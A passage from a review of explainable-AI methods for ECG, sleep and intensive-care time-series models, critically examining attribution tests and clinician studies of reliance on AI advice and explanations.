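| KernelSHAP (SHAP with independent replacement) | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime (SHAP adapted to time series) | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| WinIT (conditional replacement over a window) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
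| Dynamask (blurs the series instead of blanking it) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

WinIT and Dynamask, which keep the altered series realistic, never attributed importance to readings that a model did not use. But WinIT missed the reading that the second model did use, and Dynamask gave it very little importance.

The argument is weaker than the title suggests. According to one of the paper's theorems, SHAP credits the unused reading whichever kind of replacement it uses, but that reading scores zero in the KernelSHAP row and in the calculation for the two-reading example. The theorem's proof works only for conditional replacement. The paper's central proof uses a different score from conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP gives the first reading 0.9 for *f* = *x*₂ and −1.08 for *f* = *x*₂ − 1.8*x*₁. These scores differ in sign, but a list that ranked inputs by the size of their scores alone would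 hardly separate the two functions.

The last column is also debatable. The extra term stays at zero only while both sensors work. If one slips, the two models give different outputs, and someone relying on the model would have good reason to know that. Taken strictly, the criterion also gives no credit to an input whose value the other inputs already determine, so when two readings determine each other, neither gets any, which is odd. Neighbouring ECG samples nearly determine each other.

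Part of the objection still holds. People who use a ranked list can't treat credit given to an early measurement as evidence that the model used it unless they know how the software replaced the missing values.

### Tests on ECG models

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, ran the largest of these tests on real recordings. They had 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients, each reduced to a median beat, a single representative heartbeat with most of the noise averaged out. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All were accurate, with an average AUC above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case of the condition above a random non-case, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Because heat maps take far more computing than predictions, the test set had only 1,351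 ECGs from 250 patients.

Arends and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods. Methods built on similar mathematics sometimes agreed closely, with correlations as high as 0.96, but correlations between methods from different families were uniformly low. Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different quantities. But even a single method gave different attributions for the same ECG when applied to different networks trained for the same diagnosis. The average correlation between networks was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods, with a low of 0.29 and a high of 0.82.

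The maps could differ this much and still be faithful, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of the heartbeat. But if a hospital installed a retrained version of the same model, the new map could mark a different part of the same ECG, even with the same diagnosis. Physicians who had learned to read the old maps would have to learn to read the new ones.

Another test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should then lose all resemblance to the original map. Most maps did, but those from three methods kept some resemblance even after every layer was random, so part of each of those maps came from something other than what the network had learned. This test used a single network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

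The last test altered the 30 percent of points that each method scored highest, in steps of 1 percent. The AUC fell to about 0.75 for most methods and to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the ECG. It was still 0.92 for GradCAM, which marks broad regions using the network's last layers, so most of the points GradCAM marked mattered little to the network's performance.

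SmoothGrad also had the highest agreement across retrained networks, at 0.82, so it came first on two tests. But it was one of the three methods whose maps changed little when the network's weights were randomized. A vendor could truthfully report either the first places or the randomization result. Some of SmoothGrad's consistency may come from the shape of the ECG, which stays the same whatever the network has learned.

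### Maps that follow the tallest wave

In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) used cardiology guidelines, which specify where to look for many conditions. They trained one network for each of four conditions on a public ECG collection and averaged the heat maps from 13 gradient-based methods over many heartbeats. Then they measured how much of the positive score fell in the region the guidelines specify.

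For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, that region is the ST segment. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, put 4.6 percent of its score there, while random scoring would have put 38.1 percent. A modified version of LRP put 63.8 percent there for the same network and the same ECGs. Gumpfer and colleagues point out that one network can't account for both LRP figures. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one condition.

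Integrated gradients tends to give high scores to tall parts of the signal because its formula multiplies the averaged slope by (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ), the distance between the signal and the baseline. With a flat baseline, that distance is large at the tall spike of each heartbeat and close to zero along the ST segment, even if the network depends heavily on that segment. Across the four conditions, the scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with the height of the signal. The modification that fixed LRP replaces the signal's value with its sign, plus or minus one, so that height no longer counts.

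The guideline test measures plausibility. A network might detect ischaemia from some other part of the heartbeat, and a faithful map would then score badly. The test also covers only ECGs that the networks had correctly flagged, so it can't show what the maps look like when the network is wrong, which is when a physician most needs them.

Amplitude also makes it harder to interpret maps that pass other tests. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, removing the 20 percent of points with the highest scores cut the model's confidence by 42.6 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for randomly chosen points, so the maps clearly contained some information about the model. The paper also found that 61.4 percent of the importance fell on the QRS complex, the main spike of the heartbeat, and presented this as agreement with clinical expectations.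 But the QRS complex is usually the tallest part of the trace, and integrated gradients was one of the two methods used. A method that mostly followed signal height would have produced a similar result.

### When two tests disagree about the same map

On real recordings, nobody knows exactly which points a model used. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, therefore built artificial series of 150 points in which they knew where the useful information was. Each series was random noise with one pattern, such as a pulse or a short wave, added at a random position. The two classes had the same kind of pattern and differed only in its height or length. Networks learned to separate the classes, mostly with over 90 percent accuracy.

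They then evaluated each attribution on two measures, and a good attribution should do well on both. The first measured how well the highest-scored points matched the location of the pattern. The second measured how much more the network's confidence fell when they altered the highest-scored points first than when they started with the lowest-scored points.

The location score favoured the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the alteration score favoured the other class in six. Across individual series, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Changing only the value that replaced the altered points could also change the result. In one dataset, the same integrated-gradients maps scored 0.33 on one class with random noise as the replacement and 0.72 with zeros. On the other class, switching from noise to zeros lowered the score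 from 0.18 to about zero.

One likely reason is that a network may need only part of a pattern. To recognise a sudden rise in level, for example, it may use only the edge where the level changes. A faithful map would mark only that edge and score lower for leaving the rest of the window blank. A network may also rely on an accidental difference between the classes, a danger Baer (2026) warns about in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such tests. A faithful map would then mark places that the researchers had labelled irrelevant.

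Alteration tests, also called deletion or perturbation tests, come closer to measuring faithfulness because they use the model itself. But they measure how the model responds to a particular kind of change in its input, so one deletion score with one replacement value is weak evidence of faithfulness.

Another problem with forecasts is that a good average result may not apply to the case at hand. Kechyn tested attributions on 30 series drawn at random from a panel of 174,685, each covering one grocery item in one store. Hiding inputs in order of attributed importance changed the forecast faster than hiding them in random order, with an average gap of 0.22 between the two curves. Starting from a blank input and revealing the most important parts first also recovered the forecast faster than revealing them in random order, with an average gap of 0.27. Both results are unlikely to be due to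 chance.

The standard deviations across series were 0.24 and 0.44, at least as large as the averages. If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, the attribution order would do worse than random for nearly one series in five on the first test and more than one in four on the second. A store manager looking at one item's explanation cannot tell whether that item is one of these series. Kechyn's tests also appear to rank single inputs by a gradient-based form of SHAP, so they are weaker evidence for the breakdown into groups such as "recent trend" and "promotion" that a manager would read.

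### What a readable ECG model costs

These results strengthen Rudin's case for models that people can read directly, provided those models lose little accuracy. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) measured that loss in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*. They trained a network to compress each heartbeat into a few dozen features, each corresponding to a gradual change in the shape of the trace, such as a wider spike or a flatter T wave. They then used the same features to make predictions with two models. The first was a linear model, which adds up the features with fixed weights, so a reader can see what each one contributes. The second was a small neural network, which can combine the features in more complicated ways, but a reader can no longer see each one's contribution.

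| Task | Linear model | Neural network on the same features |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating age (average error in years) | 10.07 | 8.52 |
| Identifying sex (AUC) | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Predicting death within five years (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The readable version was less accurate on all three tasks. Cardiologists have no standard ECG rule for these tasks, so the useful information may lie in combinations of features that a weighted sum can't capture. The loss in accuracy could be smaller for a diagnosis with well-known signs.

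An interpretable model can sometimes outperform one that works directly from the raw signal. *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (2026) describes a model that detects weakly pumping hearts, using deep learning to first turn the ECG into a table of interpretable predictors. On a public benchmark, it outperformed the Columbia mini model, a network that uses the raw ECG, though this is a single comparison with one competitor.

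Developers can also check a model's outputs, without a heat map, against something clinicians already measure. *Associations Between Echocardiographic Traits and AI–ECG Predictions of Heart Failure* (Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ECG-based risk scores with ultrasound measurements of the heart in 8,147 patients. The strongest correlation, 0.57, was with a measure of how well the main pumping chamber shortens as it contracts. The model was never given an ultrasound, so this is decent evidence that its scores track heart function. That evidence applies to patients as a group, and with a correlation of 0.57, the score for any one patient could easily be wrong.

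### Common misreadings

Even a faithful attribution is easy to misread. Four mistakes follow from how the methods work and would arise even among readers who know what a SHAP value is.

- Taking the model's use of an input for a cause in the world. An attribution measures how the model's output responds when software changes its inputs, and nothing in the calculation involves the patient or the market. A load forecast may give most of its credit to yesterday's load, but cutting yesterday's consumption would not have made tomorrow's weather any milder. In the same way, a large score for promotions means that a sales model relies on the promotion signal. It doesn't show that the next promotion will sell more.

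- Taking "where" for "why". A heat map has one number for each point, so it can't represent a relationship between points. This is why a marked ST segment leaves open whether its height or its slope mattered. A marked T wave, as Arends and colleagues note, could even refer to the length of the interval that ends with it.

- Taking an unmarked stretch for a normal one. Integrated gradients with a flat baseline gives almost no credit to a flat stretch of signal, even if the flatness is the abnormality. In atrial fibrillation, for instance, the small P wave that normally comes before each spike is missing, and there is little signal left to colour. Occlusion can leave two abnormal leads unmarked because each makes the other redundant. The model may also simply have ignored an abnormality, so a blank stretch still needs reading.

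- Taking a plausible map for a correct output. The software computes the map from the model and the signal, without access to the true diagnosis. So a faithful map can look convincing even when the output is wrong, as when inflammation around the heart passes for a heart attack. Both Gumpfer and colleagues and *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* averaged their maps over correctly classified ECGs only. Neither can therefore show that maps look any less sensible when the model is wrong.

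## Experiments with heart and sleep recordings

Cabitza and colleagues used their scheme of eight reliance patterns in an experiment on ECG reading. They recruited 44 cardiology doctors in Siena (25 residents and 19 specialists) and showed them 20 ECGs, each with a suggested diagnosis and a short written explanation. The doctors believed that both came from an AI system, but the researchers had set the suggestions so that 14 of the 20 were right, and a cardiologist had written the explanations. For atrial fibrillation, for example, the explanation pointed to missing P waves and irregularly spaced main spikes. Eight of the 20 explanations were wrong or partly irrelevant.

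One group of 21 readers diagnosed each ECG without advice, then could revise their diagnosis after seeing the advice and again after seeing the explanation. The other 23 readers saw the advice with the ECG, gave a diagnosis, and could revise it after seeing the explanation.

| Readers | Unaided | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, own diagnosis first | 45% | 63% | 67% |
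| Specialists, own diagnosis first | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| Residents, advice first | not measured | 83% | 82% |
| Specialists, advice first | not measured | 82% | 82% |

Advice helped the residents a great deal. Explanations raised accuracy by at most four more points, and their overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.081), although a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

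With explanations, readers who had diagnosed first took more of the good advice (RAIR rose) but also gave up more of their own right answers (RSR fell). Cabitza and colleagues interpret the fall in RSR as automation bias. Accuracy still rose slightly, for the same reason as in the worked example. The cases where only the model is right outnumber those where only the reader is right by exactly the gap between their accuracies. That gap was 25 points for residents (70 minus 45), so extra switching mostly helped them, but it was only four points for specialists, who had little to gain from switching more.

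However, the explanation always came last, so its measured effect includes the effect of having another chance to reconsider. A control group that looked at the ECG again without an explanation would have separated the two effects.

### The white-box paradox

Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for cases where explanations meant to turn a "black box" into a transparent "white box" either don't change people's decisions or make those decisions worse. In their ECG results, the explanations made no difference. In a parallel study, 12 radiologists read knee scans, and heat maps seemed to lower accuracy when the radiologists had made their own diagnosis first. Among the less specialised readers, accuracy was 84 percent with advice alone and 73 percent with advice and a heat map. Among the subspecialists, it was 85 and 80 percent. The study was too small for these drops to reach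 significance.

*Painting the Black Box White* (2023), a companion paper on the same 44 ECG readers, suggests how an explanation could mislead people. Readers rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was, and the researchers had told them that "appropriate" included being correct. Wrong explanations got about the same ratings as right ones (p = 0.79). This casts doubt on the idea that people will notice bad reasons, even when they can check them, as a cardiologist can check "there are no P waves" against the trace.

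After seeing an explanation, the readers changed their diagnosis significantly more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong. Whether the explanation was right made no clear difference on its own.

Residents' trust in AI support rose over the session, while specialists' trust did not clearly change. Readers who rated the explanations highly also tended to finish with more trust (correlation 0.71). But readers rated right and wrong explanations almost the same, so their ratings were a poor basis for trust. The paper acknowledges that its design can't separate the explanations' contribution to the rise from that of the advice.

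### Advice before or after the first reading

The order of the steps had the largest effect in the ECG study. Readers who saw the advice first were right on about 82 percent of cases, while specialists who diagnosed first were right on only 68 percent with the same advice on the same ECGs. Accepting every suggestion would have given a score of 70 percent. Even if the readers who saw the advice first accepted all 14 right suggestions, they must also have corrected, on average, more than two of the six wrong ones.

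Cabitza and colleagues did not expect this. They suggest that people who have committed to a diagnosis tend to defend it, whereas people who see the advice first treat it as a first impression and then examine the trace more carefully. If so, the result is a problem for cognitive forcing, in which people often record their own answer first.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. The advice-first group never diagnosed an ECG unaided, so nobody can check whether those 23 readers were simply better. Some readers also seem to have left cases unfinished. The researchers collected 1,352 responses, but complete participation would have produced 2,180 if each response is one diagnosis. To avoid putting readers off, the researchers made sure the advice was right on the first five ECGs, but it was right on only nine of the other 15. Anyone who stopped early would therefore have received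 a higher share of correct advice, and if more people stopped early in the advice-first group, that group's accuracy would be inflated.

The knee study only partly supports the order effect. Without heat maps, radiologists did about as well when they diagnosed first (84 and 85 percent) as when they saw the advice first (81 and 85 percent). Seeing the advice first was an advantage only when there was also a heat map.

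Cabitza and colleagues still recommend that when a hospital introduces a system, and at intervals afterwards, clinicians make their own diagnosis before seeing its advice. Without these unaided diagnoses, the hospital can't tell whether the advice is correcting its staff or misleading them.

### Eight sleep scorers and a real model

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, used a working model and professional scorers of sleep recordings. An arousal is a brief shift in brain activity that interrupts sleep, and sleep clinics use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. To count them, a trained scorer goes through an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements, muscle activity, breathing and pulse, and marks where each arousal starts. Eight scorers, all with at least four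 years' experience, each scored about three hours from each of four patients' recordings.

The model suggested stretches where an arousal probably began. Its developers had set its threshold low so that it would miss few arousals, which also produced many false alarms. In two conditions, scorers had the suggestions from the start. In the other two, they scored the recording alone and then used the suggestions as a check. In each pair, one version was opaque and the other transparent.

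The transparent version showed scorers a curve of the model's confidence over time, the threshold, the most likely starting point of each arousal, an attribution over the ten most important channels, and a chart ranking the 20 channels that mattered most overall. Because scorers saw all of these together, any benefit could have come from the confidence curve alone. One participant said they missed the threshold and the confidence in the opaque version.

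Scorers disagree so much about arousals that the study needed two reference standards. Agreement among the eight participants and the original clinical scorer was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). One standard was the clinic's annotation, which came from the same source as the model's training data. The other was a consensus of that annotation and the eight participants' unaided marks.

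The researchers compared each set of marks with the reference using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of marked arousals that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's arousals that the scorer marked.

Measured against the clinic's annotation, scorers improved from 0.42 alone to 0.56 when they used the model as a check, but the model alone reached 0.70. Measured against the consensus, they scored 0.57 both alone and with the model (difference 0.003, 95% interval −0.030 to 0.037). Recall went up and precision went down.

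With the model's help, the eight participants each marked about 13 more arousals that were in the consensus and about 34 more that were not. One scorer accepted nearly every suggestion, but even without that person, the scorers added more than two false arousals for every true one. The consensus somewhat favours unaided scoring, because the participants' own unaided marks helped to define it. Still, Kraft and colleagues conclude that scorers could not reliably tell the model's right suggestions from its wrong ones.

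Scorers added more marks with the transparent version than with the opaque one. They were also more willing to reconsider their own work with it, since half of them deleted at least one mark, while only one scorer did with the opaque version. But they added far more marks than they deleted with both versions.

### Where the 30 percent comes from

In the study's main result, transparent assistance used as a check improved performance by about 30 percent over opaque assistance. The comparison uses the scorers' F1 scores, each divided by the model's F1 on the same recording, measured against the clinic's annotation, rather than the raw scores.

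| Condition | Model alone | Scorers with model | Scorers ÷ model | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, transparent | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 66 min |
| Check, opaque | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| From the start, transparent | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 36 min |
| From the start, opaque | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 18 min |

The 30 percent figure is the ratio of 0.90 to 0.69. The scorers' actual F1 was only 13 percent higher in the transparent check (0.59 against 0.52). The rest of the increase comes from dividing by the model's score, which happened to be lower on the recording used for the transparent condition. When scorers had the model from the start, their actual F1 was lower with transparency, but dividing by the model's score turns this into a small gain that was not significant.

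Kraft and colleagues divide people's scores by the model's because people have less to gain from a weaker model. This correction is reasonable up to a point, but it is right only if people's scores rise and fall in proportion to the model's. Suppose a scorer ignored the model and got an F1 of 0.50 on both recordings. The division would give 0.76 for the transparent recording and 0.67 for the opaque one, and transparency would appear to have raised the score by 14 percent.

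The real scorers partly followed the model, typically closing a little under half of the gap between their unaided F1 and the model's. If unaided scoring was equally good on both recordings, correcting for this behaviour would put the gain at roughly 20 percent. But the paper reports the unaided F1 scores for the two recordings together, so readers can't check that assumption from the published figures.

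The more serious problem is that each condition used only one recording, the same one for all eight scorers. Any peculiarity of that patient's night therefore looks like an effect of the condition. The significance tests assess whether the difference would hold for other scorers, but not whether it would hold for other patients. The researchers had tried to pick recordings on which the model performed similarly, and its F1 over the whole night was 0.73 and 0.72 on the two recordings used for checking. But the participants stopped at 1 a.m., and up to that point its F1 was 0.66 and 0.75.

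Scorers also spent far longer in the transparent conditions, partly because the protocol required them to engage with the explanations, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. Giving half the scorers the opaque version of each recording and the other half the transparent version would have removed the problem with the recordings. A version with only the confidence display would have shown whether the attributions added anything.

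### Better counts with the wrong arousals

Clinicians base a diagnosis on the number of arousals, so Kraft and colleagues also analysed total counts. Transparency made no significant difference to these results, but when people used the model did. Their errors relative to the model's were much smaller when they used it as a check. However, the recordings in this comparison also differed.

The two check conditions allow a fairer comparison, because every scorer had first counted the same recording unaided. The average error fell from 35 arousals to 21 with the transparent version, and from 31 to 27 with the opaque one. This is the study's best evidence for transparency, but neither improvement over unaided scoring was statistically significant on the paper's count-accuracy score.

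A better count is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. Unaided scorers marked too few arousals by the clinic's standard, so accepting almost any suggestion brought their total closer to the clinic's. Across the two check recordings, scorers with the model marked 154 arousals on average, close to the clinic's 160, but 66 of those marks were false and 72 of the clinic's arousals were missing.

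One scorer's results show how this can reward over-reliance. Given opaque suggestions from the start, this person looked only at the stretches the model had flagged, accepted nearly all of them and finished in five minutes. Their count was the best of the eight scorers in that condition because the model did well on that recording. They also had the lowest F1 against the consensus, with or without the model, and later wrote that the model had marked 95 percent correctly. On a recording where the model missed more, skipping the unflagged signal would have caused omissions that no explanation could reveal.

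The eight participants strongly preferred the transparent version. On ten-point scales, they rated its usefulness at 9.0 and their trust in it at 8.8, against 7.4 and 7.3 for the opaque version. They also rated its suggestions as easier to validate, and all eight said the explanations had helped them do so. One participant said the transparent version made scoring much faster. It did when this person had the model's suggestions from the start, but when they used the model as a check, scoring took about twice as long with the transparent version as with the opaque one. Six of the eight preferred to have suggestions from the start, although their counts were more accurate when they used the model as a check.

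### A chart that should have raised questions

Abdominal breathing ranked first in the chart of overall channel importance, followed by pulse and then chest breathing. Under the rules of sleep medicine, an arousal must be visible in the brain waves. A scorer who accepted the chart as accurate had good reason to wonder whether the model was detecting arousals or the breathing problems that often cause them. If it was detecting breathing problems, it might miss arousals that occur without them.

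One participant wrote that the model used very different data from what a scorer normally looks at, and another wanted it to give more weight to the brain waves. Yet all eight participants called the explanations completely understandable, and the average plausibility rating was 8.5 out of 10.

The chart may also misrepresent the model. The attribution method compares the signal with a baseline, and Kraft and colleagues used random noise for it. They acknowledge that this could distort the results for some channels, and add that any unfaithful explanations would be a chance to see whether participants noticed. But they couldn't identify which explanations were unfaithful, so they couldn't score anyone on this. A second method agreed closely with the first on which channels mattered overall (a rank correlation of 0.93), but it used the same noise baseline, so both could share the same distortion.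 On the one arousal the researchers examined in detail, the two methods agreed only weakly about when most channels mattered.

### Marking the trace without naming the disease

*Tell Me or Show Me?* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting on its own. At the university hospital in Würzburg, 23 physicians each diagnosed nine ECGs. Three were plain, three had the diagnostically relevant segments marked in colour, and three came with a written diagnosis. The researchers told the physicians that the support came from a very good but imperfect algorithm, although it was always right.

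Average accuracy was 56 percent on plain ECGs, 66 percent with marks and 80 percent with a written diagnosis. Only the difference between the plain ECG and the written diagnosis was significant. The marks increased the share of viewing time participants spent on the relevant segments from 31 to 50 percent, but time spent there did not correlate with accuracy. A mark shows where an abnormality is but not what it means, so it does little to help a physician who can't interpret the segment.

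Fourteen of the 23 participants preferred the written diagnosis. Many found the marks distracting and hard to ignore, and some said the marks disrupted their usual way of reading an ECG. Participants also felt less autonomous with marks than with a plain trace. This is a practical drawback of heat maps in general, because a physician who normally reads an ECG in a fixed order may skip steps when part of it is already coloured.

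The study never showed marks and a diagnosis together, as most heat maps do, so it can't be used to measure what an explanation adds to advice. It also can't be used to measure over-reliance, because none of the advice was wrong. It does show some under-reliance, since physicians shown the right diagnosis still averaged only 80 percent. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some physicians rejected the diagnosis because they couldn't find the evidence for it on the trace. If that is correct, marking the evidence as well as giving the diagnosis might raise RAIR, which a future study could test.

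### The missing comparison

None of these studies changed only the explanation.

| Study | Source of the advice | Wrong advice included | What else changed with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabitza and colleagues, ECG study | Researchers | Yes, 6 of 20 cases | An extra chance to revise |
| Kraft and colleagues | Real model | Yes | Recording, confidence display, time spent |
| Grundgeiger and colleagues | Researchers | No | Marks replaced the diagnosis |

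Researchers who simulate advice can decide how often it is wrong. But an explanation written by a cardiologist differs from one that software computes, because it names a finding in medical language and its errors are the kind a person might make. The Siena experiment therefore provides decent evidence about persuasive text but little about heat maps.

Even with a real model, a study that only compares people with and without the model can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the model's output. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six physicians read 403 ECGs for disease of the heart muscle. They averaged 65 percent accuracy alone, compared with 83 percent for the model, and their average improved with the model's help. With a gap that large, people can improve a lot just by agreeing with the model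 more often, whatever the screen shows beside its output.

*Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025), a trial registered in October 2025, would come closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. About 130 physicians and medical students would first diagnose ECGs unaided, then diagnose more with a model's estimated probability of a heart attack. The trial would randomly assign them to see the probability alone or with a Grad-CAM heat map, with about 50 people planned for each group. Both groups would get the same kind of advice, so a difference between them could reasonably be attributed to the heat map.

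The planned outcomes are less well suited to measuring appropriate reliance. One is how close a physician's estimated probability is to the model's, so agreeing with the model improves the score even when the model is wrong. The unaided round also seems to use different ECGs from the round with advice. If so, the researchers could not calculate RAIR or RSR, because physicians would not have given a first answer for the cases with advice. They could still compare how often each group accepts the model's errors, if the second round includes enough errors.

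With 50 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. It could therefore miss a small effect, although adjusting for the unaided round would help. A null result would be hard to generalise, because Grad-CAM did poorly in the tests by Arends and colleagues, and a more faithful heat map might do better. Bauer planned to finish collecting data in December 2025. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no data or papers from the trial, and no results appear to have come out since.

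## Experiments with intensive-care and surgical data

Data keep arriving during intensive care and surgery, whereas an ECG is complete by the time a doctor reads it. These data include oxygen levels every minute or so, blood tests every few hours, and a running record of drugs and fluids. A model may use these series to warn of an event, such as a drop in blood oxygen within five minutes, or to recommend a treatment, such as a drug dose for the next hour. Researchers can usually check a warning against what happened next, but they often have nothing to check a recommended dose against.

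Several of the experiments concern sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat the low pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Badly wrong doses of either can kill, but within a wide range specialists disagree about the best dose, and a patient's outcome doesn't show whether another dose would have been better. Researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR without a right answer, so they measure how much the advice changes the dose, or they test people with advice so extreme that nearly every specialist would call it dangerous.

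### Explaining half of a recommendation

Two of the experiments used versions of the AI Clinician, the best-known model for sepsis treatment. Its developers split each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and grouped blocks with similar readings into 750 states. The model uses reinforcement learning, a method for seeking the actions with the best long-run results, in this case survival. For each state, it estimates the value of 25 actions (five fluid levels combined with five vasopressor levels) and recommends the one with the highest value.

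The model therefore assigns the patient to a state, then looks up the best action for that state. In both experiments, the explanation was a list of important readings, and it covered only the assignment to a state.

The explanations in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) listed the five readings closest to the average for the patient's state. If a patient's sodium matched that average and their blood pressure was far below it, the list could include sodium and omit blood pressure. Several doctors commented that the listed readings didn't seem physiologically plausible as reasons for the dose, which is unsurprising given how the software chose them.

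In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model on newer records and trained a separate classifier to predict whether a patient belonged to a given state. They showed clinicians the SHAP values for that classifier. One clinician wondered why a low blood urea level would be a reason to start fluids and not vasopressors. The SHAP values couldn't answer this, because they explained why the patient was assigned to that state, not why patients in that state should get fluids.

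These lists are common in medical software, so how doctors respond to them matters. But even if the lists have little effect, a better explanation might have more.

### Does the explanation move the decision?

In the 2023 dosing experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four as practice. For each case they chose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. Each doctor saw some patients' data alone and other patients' data with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the model's dose, or the model's dose with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how far the average dose shifted between conditions.

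When doctors saw their peers' doses, the fluid dose differed by 70 ml per hour from that of doctors who saw only the data. The difference was 90 ml per hour when they saw the model's dose and 85 when they also saw the explanation. The effect of the model was statistically significant with and without the explanation, but the effect of peers was not. For vasopressors, the dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute both with and without the explanation.

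The size of these shifts is hard to interpret because the calculation counts a move in either direction as positive. It therefore doesn't show whether doctors moved towards the model's dose or away from it, and small chance differences between two groups who saw identical screens would also count as a shift. The comparison between conditions is more informative, and the study detected no added effect from the explanation there.

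Doctors took 79 seconds per case with the model's dose alone and 83 seconds with the explanation, a difference well within chance. They may have read the five items very quickly or skipped them. Nagendran and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for the result. The dose alone may already have influenced the doctors as much as it could, the explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone, or the doctors may have settled early on a rule of thumb for using or ignoring it.

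The doctors also rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the model's dosing advice when it came with an explanation.

The doctors' prescriptions also spread further apart when the advice was higher than their usual dose, and moved closer together when it was lower. Perhaps some doctors accepted a high dose while others refused it. An average shift of 90 ml per hour could therefore come from every doctor changing the dose a little or from a few changing it a lot, and only the second case would worry a hospital much.

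Sivaraman and colleagues also found little difference in a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians at a large American hospital system. Each clinician made treatment decisions for four patients from real records while thinking aloud: one without the model, one with the model's recommendation in words, one with an added chart of the five most important readings, and one with a chart that compared five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each for similar patients. For each of two treatments, participants chose whether to start or increase it, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

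They made the same choice as the model about 42 percent of the time in all three conditions with advice. Without seeing the advice, they would have matched it 33 percent of the time. Each condition had only 24 decisions, so the difference is about ten matches versus eight. A study this small could easily miss a real effect of the explanations, or of the advice itself.

Participants rated the model 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.43) when they saw the chart of important readings than when they saw the recommendation in words. They also rated its contribution to their confidence 1.08 points higher (0.51 to 1.66). But their confidence in the treatments they chose did not differ significantly between conditions. They found cases harder when they saw the chart of alternative treatments than when they had no model.

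Some of the increase in the ratings may have come from practice, because all participants used the plain version before they saw the explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a recommendation made no significant difference to professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

### An experiment in which the explanation did persuade

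Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, got a different result with a model whose input is a patient's sequence of visits and the diagnoses from each. They analysed responses from 28 health workers recruited online, including 20 nurses and five doctors. For each of two patients, participants estimated the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack, then saw the model's answer and estimated again.

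For one of the two patients, participants saw only the model's prediction. For the other, they also saw an explanation that coloured the past diagnoses that had mattered most to the prediction, added diagnoses whose absence had mattered, and summarised both in words. The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation, meaning that at least half of the participants ignored the prediction completely, and 0.31 with it. The difference was statistically significant. With the explanation, someone who first estimated 40 percent would typically have moved to about 59 percent.

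The participants didn't say they trusted the version with an explanation more, and many were dissatisfied with the explanation. One doctor said it made the decision longer and more arduous. The explanation influenced them even though they didn't much like it, which is nearly the reverse of what happened in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues.

| Study | Measure of influence | Advice alone | With explanation |
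|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | Shift in fluid dose | 90 ml/h | 85 ml/h |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Same choice as the model | about 42% | about 42% |
| Panigutti and colleagues | Median weight of advice | 0 | 0.31 |

Much of the difference may come from the advice itself, before any explanation was added. Panigutti and colleagues' model output only a yes, without a probability, while participants had to answer in percentages, so an explanation could still add a lot of influence. In the dosing experiment, the model recommended a dose in the units the doctors needed, and that dose already influenced them without an explanation.

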